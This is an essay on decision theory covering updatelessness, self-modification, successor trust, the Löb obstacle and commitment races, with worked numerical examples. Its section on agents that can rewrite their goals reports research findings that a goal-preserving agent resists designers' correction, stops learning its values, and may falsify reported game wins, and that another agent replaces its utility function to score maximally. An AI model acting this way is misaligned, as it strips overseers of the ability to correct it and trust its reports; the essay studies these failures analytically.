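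An updateless agent's lack of regret is also weak evidence in favour of its policy. Its prior never changes, so its ranking of policies never changes either, and it satisfies Desire Reflection however foolish the prior was. For example, an agent that refuses to pay on Earth for the sake of Lizard World will never regret that policy. An updating agent's regret can at least alert it to evidence that its earlier estimates were wrong.

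### Blaming oneself for not having thought longer

An agent that has just found a proof may feel that it should have done so sooner, since the proof required no new evidence. Suppose the traveller had the builder's drawings but stayed at home without doing the sums. A month later she does them and finds that the bridge was sound. A coherent agent with those drawings would have been wrong to stay, because they already settled the question. But that standard would fault everyone who has ever missed a theorem. For an agent with limited time, it is fairer to ask whether thinking longer was worth the time, judging by what she could tell then.

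If she was sure she could finish the sums, doing them was worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to her, because she would then have crossed only if the bridge was sound. If the work would have lowered her payoff by 1, she should blame herself for skipping it, even if the sums turn out to show that the bridge was unsound, so that staying at home was the right act and skipping the work did no harm. If she had only a one in ten chance of finishing in time, trying was worth 0.6, which is less than the 1 she would have lost by doing the work, so she was right not to try.

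Hindsight makes such estimates look worse than they were. A two-line proof may have taken a year to find, because nobody knew which two lines to write. She should therefore judge her earlier self by how long she could have expected the search to take, not by the length of the proof.

She can also be at fault for a credence even when she isn't at fault for lacking a proof. She isn't to blame for assigning 0.1 to each possible value of a remote digit of pi. But if she also assigned 0.1 to each digit as the next output of the slow program that had only ever printed 0, 1 or 2, she ignored a pattern she had already seen.

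The test for foreseen regret also applies to belief changes that come from thinking. An agent about to calculate a digit of pi knows that one side of a bet on it will soon look obviously right. This gives her no reason to change her bet, because she doesn't know which side. But if careful checking has nearly always shown that her rough calculations overstate the strength of bridges, she can foresee the direction of the correction. She should lower her estimate now, even if she has no time to check it.

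It is harder to say how much thinking an agent should have done before a counterfactual mugging about mathematics. *Two Types of Updatelessness* describes a predictor whose gamble depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime, and discusses how many heuristics for recognizing primes the agent should use. Suppose the number has about 100 digits, and the agent would pay $10 if it is not prime and receive $1,000 if it is. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime, so a policy of paying loses about $5.60 on average. If the agent notices that the last digit is 7, the chance rises to about one in 92, and the policy gains about $1 on average. If the agent then adds up the digits and finds that the number is divisible by 3, it knows that the number is not prime and that the policy would lose $10.

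Each check takes seconds, so in an ordinary bet the agent would deserve blame for skipping them. But in the mugging, an agent that works out the answer and refuses to pay when the number isn't prime will get nothing when it is. The essay finds no clear way to separate the thinking the agent should use from the thinking it should set aside. The effort involved can't separate them, because here even effortless thinking can leave the agent worse off.

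## Whether to modify oneself in advance

An agent that foresees how it will later choose can leave its later self free or fix the choice now. To decide between them, it can use its present credences to compare the policy it would follow if left free with the policy a restraint would make it follow:

$$\text{worth of binding} = EU_0(\text{policy if bound}) - EU_0(\text{policy if left free})$$

Here $EU_0$ is expected utility by its present credences. The agent should bind itself if the difference is more than the restraint costs. For three of the earlier cases, with the best possible restraint, the figures are:

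| What the traveller foresees | Left free | Bound | Worth of binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector's report | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| The report, then tampering that sets her credence to 0.95 | −2 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Counterfactual mugging, if she chooses by updated credences | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Ordinary learning gives her no reason to bind herself, because her later self will do what she wants anyway. Tampering does give her a reason, because it would make her cross after a fail, but she could do equally well by protecting the belief, for instance by staying away from the man from the toll company. In the mugging, her later belief about the coin is true, so protecting or improving it would not help, and she would have to change how she acts on it.

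Real restraints are often cruder than these. Suppose there is a probability $d$ that the man will tamper with her credence after the report, and her only protection is a friend who will take her boots and never return them. Without her boots she stays at home, which is worth 0. If she keeps them, her expected value is 3.8(1 − $d$) − 2$d$ = 3.8 − 5.8$d$. She should give up her boots only if $d$ is above about 0.655. Below that, she would lose more from being unable to act on the report than she would gain from being protected against the tampering.

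The formula also relies on present credences even when they are the distorted ones. Foreseeing a disagreement with a later self doesn't tell an agent which of the two should restrain the other. Suppose the man has already tampered with her credence, no inspection is due, and the effect will wear off overnight. At 0.95 she values crossing at 8.5, and she foresees that tomorrow, back at 0.6, she will stay at home. By the formula, forcing her clear-headed self across the bridge is worth up to 8.5 to her. She avoids this mistake only if she recognizes that tomorrow's credence will be more reliable, in which case she should adopt it now.

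### What a causal decision theorist would become

Newcomb's problem gives a causal decision theorist a reason to change how she decides. In Mary's case, box B holds $1, and box A holds $10 if the predictor expected her to take only box A. Suppose he will examine her this afternoon, and this morning she can change how she chooses. She can expect $9 if she becomes someone who takes only box A, and $2 if she remains someone who takes both. Causal decision theory recommends the change because it would make the predictor more likely to put $10 in box A.

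Demski's 2015 essay on logical counterfactuals reports an early argument that such agents would adopt timeless decision theory. On that theory, an agent chooses as if it were determining the result of a calculation that a predictor may also have run. But causal reasoning supports only a narrower change. Suppose another predictor examined Mary yesterday and has already filled his boxes, so nothing she does this morning affects what is in them. If $p$ is her credence that his box A is full, taking it alone is worth 10$p$ and taking both is worth 10$p$ + 1. She therefore wants her new self to keep taking both boxes from him.

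By her own standards, she should become an agent that cooperates when the prediction was made after the change, but not when it was made earlier. The same holds for the program that was about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Suppose someone copies the program in the morning and again in the afternoon, and it rewrites itself at noon. It will cooperate with the afternoon copy, and each will get 2. It will defect against the morning copy, because rewriting itself could not affect what that copy does, and each will get 1.

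Oddly, Mary would treat two otherwise identical pairs of boxes differently depending on when somebody studied her, and that time matters only because of when she happened to get the chance to change. A causal decision theorist can reply that this is the right distinction, since Mary can still influence the afternoon's prediction but not yesterday's. Even so, Mary has a reason to change as early as possible. If similar predictors will examine her at ten, eleven and one o'clock, changing at noon gains her $7, while changing at nine gains her $21.

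An agent doesn't have to make a separate change for each predictor. It can make one general commitment to do whatever it would have committed itself to if it had thought of the case beforehand. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes someone dying of thirst in a desert. A near-perfect predictor will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 on arrival, and he can't make her pay once she is there. At the cash machine, she would like to walk away, but she reasons that the general commitment covers this case, because she would have committed herself to paying if she had thought of it beforehand. A causal decision theorist has a reason to make the general commitment before she goes into the desert. If she first thinks of it at the cash machine, it is too late to cause her rescue.

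### When an agent trusts its later self

Demski and colleagues look for agents that do not want to switch to another decision theory. In their definition, one agent (the trustor) trusts another (the trustee) if the trustor does not prefer to modify the trustee when it has the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times, or a person and a machine. Trust is relative to a list of possible modifications. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so they repeat over time, like tiles across a floor.

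Trust in this sense concerns what the later self will do, not what it will believe. An agent that satisfies Reflection may therefore still lack trust, as the traveller does in the mugging.

In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to give certain responses to later observations. Each such action has a harmless double that looks the same from outside. If a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, for instance, it can also pretend to. Given any policy π, one can replace every self-modification with its double and write the forced responses directly into the policy. The result, eff(π), is the policy's outward behaviour without the self-modification. The Policy Fairness assumption is that only this behaviour matters:

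$$\mathrm{eff}(\pi_1)=\mathrm{eff}(\pi_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_p(u\mid \pi^*=\pi_1)=\mathbb{E}_p(u\mid \pi^*=\pi_2)$$

Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because a world could otherwise punish agents for not modifying themselves. It is fair for a world to punish an agent for walking east, because the agent can walk another way, but not for being written in a particular programming language. The rich eccentric who paid travellers to decide by tossing a coin also violates the assumption, because he would not pay a traveller who made the same choices by weighing the stakes.

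Their first theorem is that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. The proof is that for any self-modifying policy π, the policy eff(π) behaves the same way outwardly without self-modification, so by Policy Fairness it is worth just as much. For example, if the traveller's best plan is to solder in a rule that makes her cross after a pass, then pretending to solder and crossing after a pass is just as good.

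The theorem does not rule out that she is indifferent and solders anyway, so it establishes something like reflective consistency, not the stronger property of reflective stability.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result, because the agent makes only one decision and so has no later decision to trust. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's principle that an account of trust must allow for a trustor that can't predict exactly what the trustee will do. Someone who already knows everything her later self will do doesn't need to trust that self's judgement.

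UDT 1.0 is a better test because it chooses each response separately, while uncertain about the others. It needs another assumption, Policy Coordination. This is the assumption that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, each action in that policy must look at least as good, considered on its own, as the agent's actual action. The second theorem is that, under Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did prefer one after some observation. By Policy Fairness, its actual policy with the self-modifications removed would be equally good. By Policy Coordination, the harmless action that this policy prescribes would have to look at least as good as the self-modifying one, which is a contradiction.

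The example of the red and green buttons shows what the new assumption excludes. An agent that expects to press red in the other round prefers red in this one too, although pressing green in both rounds is the best policy. If it could press green now and also force itself to press green in the other round, it would do so to be sure of $10, and would therefore not trust itself.

The second theorem excludes such cases only by assuming they don't occur. Demski and colleagues object that the agent's trust comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, rather than from how it makes them.

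The third theorem is meant to supply the missing reasoning. An earlier version of its proof, in an appendix, is easier to follow. Suppose that this evening the traveller is considering a modification that would force her to cross after a pass.

- Making the modification is worth as much as pretending to make it while being someone who would cross after a pass anyway. This assumes that a modification fixes only one response and cannot force further modifications.
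- That is worth no more than pretending while giving the best possible response to a pass, whatever it may be.
- She expects that whichever response comes out of a search for the best one will be worth at least that much.
- What she does this evening makes no difference to which response to a pass is best, and she knows that her later self will choose by searching for the best one.

Modifying herself is therefore worth no more to the agent than pretending to, and she concludes this without knowing whether her later self will cross. The main version of the theorem makes a weaker coordination assumption, requiring only that the response that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair of responses.

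This comes much closer to what we ordinarily mean by trusting someone's judgement, but it still requires a lot of the agent. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption about searching to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The proof also needs an agent that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. They expect that any realistic theorem about learning agents will still need some limit on modifications, because an agent that changes itself permanently never reaches a time at which it has seen all the consequences.

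Earlier work on tiling dealt with agents that act only on proof, for which Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle. Suppose a program crosses a bridge only after proving in a formal system T that the bridge is sound. To approve a successor with the same system and rule, it must prove, for every bridge, that if T proves the bridge sound, then the bridge is sound. But by Löb's theorem, a system like T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when it can prove S. So if T could prove the conditional for every bridge, it could prove every bridge sound, including unsound ones. The program could instead choose a successor with a weaker system that T can prove reliable, but that successor would in turn need a successor with a still weaker system. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that this obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent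 can be highly confident in its successor without a proof, much as a logical inductor is confident in its own later credences.

### Agents that can rewrite their goals

Trust can also fail because of how an agent values its future. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study an agent whose actions each have two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. They compare three ways such an agent might value its future.

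Their example is a program that earns rewards for playing chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest score, 1. Suppose it earns an average of 0.6 a step by playing well, would earn 0.1 a step once its utility no longer depended on the game, and weights each step 0.9 times as much as the one before. Its highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10.

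| Agent | Judges the future by | Foresees how the change affects its play | Keeps its goal | Changes its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | no | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | yes | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because it counts the scores that its later self will give. The ignorant agent assumes that it will play as well as before, so it is indifferent and might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent sees that if it made the change, it would play one more good move and then play badly, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so it keeps its goal. Gandhi refuses the pill for the same reason.

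Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original utility function in the situations it reaches. It may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for instance to run faster. Its designers don't need to penalize self-modification, which would be hard to do without discouraging useful changes.

The proof assumes that the agent's utility function and its beliefs about what it will observe do not depend on how it modifies itself. This is reasonable if nobody can look inside the agent. But it excludes Mary's predictor, who examines her after the change and then fills the box, so that what she finds there depends on how she has changed. Everitt and colleagues' theorem therefore covers ordinary learning, while Policy Fairness also allows predictors who respond to what the agent would do.

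A realistic agent wants to keep its goals, which can be a problem. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist correction. If they meant it to learn its values by gradually changing its utility function, it will want to stop learning and keep its current values. It may also remove its tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility according to its current beliefs. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

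The theorem also concerns perfect choosers, and near-perfect ones can do much worse. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that begins with a choice whose expected discounted value is within ε of the best possible. With discount factor γ, they prove that by step $t$ its self-modifications may have reduced the expected value of its future, measured from that step, by as much as

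$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.10 at step 23 and about 1.03 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches 10, everything the agent could have gained. The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. At the first step, the agent values a loss of 10 at step 67 at less than 0.01, so if it tolerates errors of 0.01, it may accept a modification that leads to this loss.

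This is a worst case, and many agents of this kind would do better. Someone who really cares less about later steps can ignore it, because the loss seen from the start never exceeds ε. But it is a warning for any designers who care about the distant future as much as the near one and introduced discounting only to make planning manageable.

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent does not deteriorate in this way if it chooses perfectly according to a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the utility function can reduce the utility it achieves by at most 0.2, and an error of 0.01 in its beliefs about each next observation by at most about 1.65, however long it has been running. It makes no modification that it would judge harmful using its almost correct knowledge. An agent that foresees being slightly wrong about the world therefore risks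 less from being able to modify itself than one that foresees choosing carelessly.

Tětek and colleagues doubt that the careless agent in their model could protect itself by taking its carelessness into account, since it would be just as careless when reasoning about its errors. They leave open whether an agent would be more reluctant to modify itself if it could reason more accurately about its own limits than about the rest of the world.

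### What binding costs

A binding commitment also prevents the agent from acting on later information that the commitment doesn't take into account. Suppose the traveller binds herself to cross only if the bridge passes inspection. She loses nothing if the inspection report is the only thing she will learn. But suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that engineers will publish a survey that settles whether the bridge is sound. If she were free to act on the survey, her expected value would be 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 3.8 = 4.46, which is 0.66 more than the 3.8 she can expect if she is bound to the inspector's verdict.

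She can avoid this loss by including the survey in her policy, but only if she has thought of the survey. She also has to decide which information her later choices should depend on, and that can be difficult when somebody else is predicting those choices.

*Open-minded updatelessness* discusses a game of Chicken that illustrates the difficulty. Alice and a predictor drive towards each other. He foresees her policy perfectly and moves first, either daring or swerving, and she sees his move before making her own. Suppose she gets 1 if only he swerves, −1 if only she does, 0 if both do, and −10 if they crash. He is probably normal and gives the best response to her policy, but with probability $q$ he is reckless and dares regardless of her policy.

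If Alice's policy is to dare regardless, a normal predictor will swerve and a reckless one will crash into her. Her expected payoff is (1 − $q$) − 10$q$ = 1 − 11$q$. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, both kinds will dare, and she gets −1. She should ignore his move if $q$ is below 2/11, or about 0.18, and respond to it otherwise.

No general rule about using information can settle this for Alice before she has beliefs about predictors. Observing everything first and deciding afterwards what to take into account doesn't avoid the problem, because that later decision either depends on what she has seen or doesn't. If it leads her to swerve once she has seen him dare, a normal predictor will foresee this and dare. If it doesn't depend on what she has seen, she has in effect fixed her policy beforehand, using whatever she believed then. Alice should ignore his move with a prior of 0.1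 and respond to it with a prior of 0.3, and she can't check either prior in time. She therefore has to weigh the benefit of learning against the benefit of being hard to influence, using a prior that may be poor.

The prior may also omit a possibility. Suppose Alice has never thought of reckless predictors. She plans to dare because she expects anyone she meets to predict this and swerve, but then she sees her opponent dare. *Open-minded updatelessness* describes two ways an updateless agent might react. A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan, so Alice crashes. This approach is consistent but not always well defined, since a driver might discover that her planned move is impossible. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had if it had been aware of the new possibility from the start, and then follows the policy that is best by that prior.

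Alice still doesn't update on his move, so her choice depends on the prior she settles on. If she decides that she should have given reckless predictors a probability of 0.3, daring was worth −2.3 by that prior and swerving −1, so she swerves. If she decides on 0.1, daring was worth −0.1, so she keeps going, even though she can now be sure of a crash because a normal predictor would have swerved. She is like the traveller who pays after the coin has landed heads, but she loses more.

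Open-mindedness can also be exploited. A normal predictor who knows that Alice would settle on 0.3 can dare so that she thinks of reckless drivers and swerves. She then gets −1 instead of the 1 that a closed-minded Alice would get. The essay shows that an agent can't in general both follow the policy that is best by its improved prior and be immune to this kind of exploitation. It favors following that policy, because an Alice who had been aware of reckless predictors from the beginning would also have wanted to swerve.

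In the comments, someone who wrote an earlier essay on commitment races objects that this only moves the problem, because agents will now compete to bring threatening possibilities to one another's attention, knowing that the victim's prior will change and the victim will give in. The reply is that other agents can influence an open-minded agent only by making it aware of things it would have wanted to know from the start. This is a good answer if the agent hears of all the relevant possibilities, but an adversary will choose which ones to mention. Like a juror who has heard only the prosecution, Alice would need to ask what the adversary has left out.

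The essay lists three reasons why an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded, at least one of which must apply if it does. Continuing to reconsider may take too much computation. The agent may expect to acquire beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. Or others may respond differently to an agent that has closed its mind, for instance because its policy is easier to predict. The second reason corresponds to the distortion in the traveller's cases, and the third to the policy-dependent payoffs.

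### Committing before others do

An agent has a further reason to bind itself early when others can do the same. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window leaves the other driver to choose between swerving and crashing. According to the earlier essay, which *Open-minded updatelessness* quotes, agents in such situations commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. They would like to learn and think more first, but another agent may commit while they wait.

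With the payoffs above, suppose each of two drivers thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other has already committed to daring, and expects that otherwise the other will see her commitment and swerve. Her expected payoff from committing now is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. If she waits, she expects the other to commit and she will have to swerve, which gives her −1, so by her own estimate she should commit. The other driver reasons the same way at the same moment, so both commit and each gets −10.

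With more thought, each driver might have realised that the other was likely to reason the same way, and that 10 per cent was therefore far too low. But each expects to lose by taking the time to think. Changing at nine o'clock instead of noon has the same drawback for Mary, because the earlier she changes, the less she will know about the predictors she is preparing for.

Open-mindedness might relieve some of this pressure, since an agent that can revise an early commitment loses less if it was a bad one. One commenter objects that in an adversarial game, any way of revoking a commitment reduces its value. The reduction depends on how likely the other driver thinks Alice is to back down. Suppose he has the same payoffs and puts that probability at $v$. Daring is then worth $v$ − 10(1 − $v$) = 11$v$ − 10 to him, and swerving is worth −1, so he will swerve unless $v$ is above 9/11, or about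 0.82. Alice can therefore keep a good deal of freedom to reconsider and still deter someone who can only guess whether she would back down, but she has no such margin against a predictor who knows exactly when she would.
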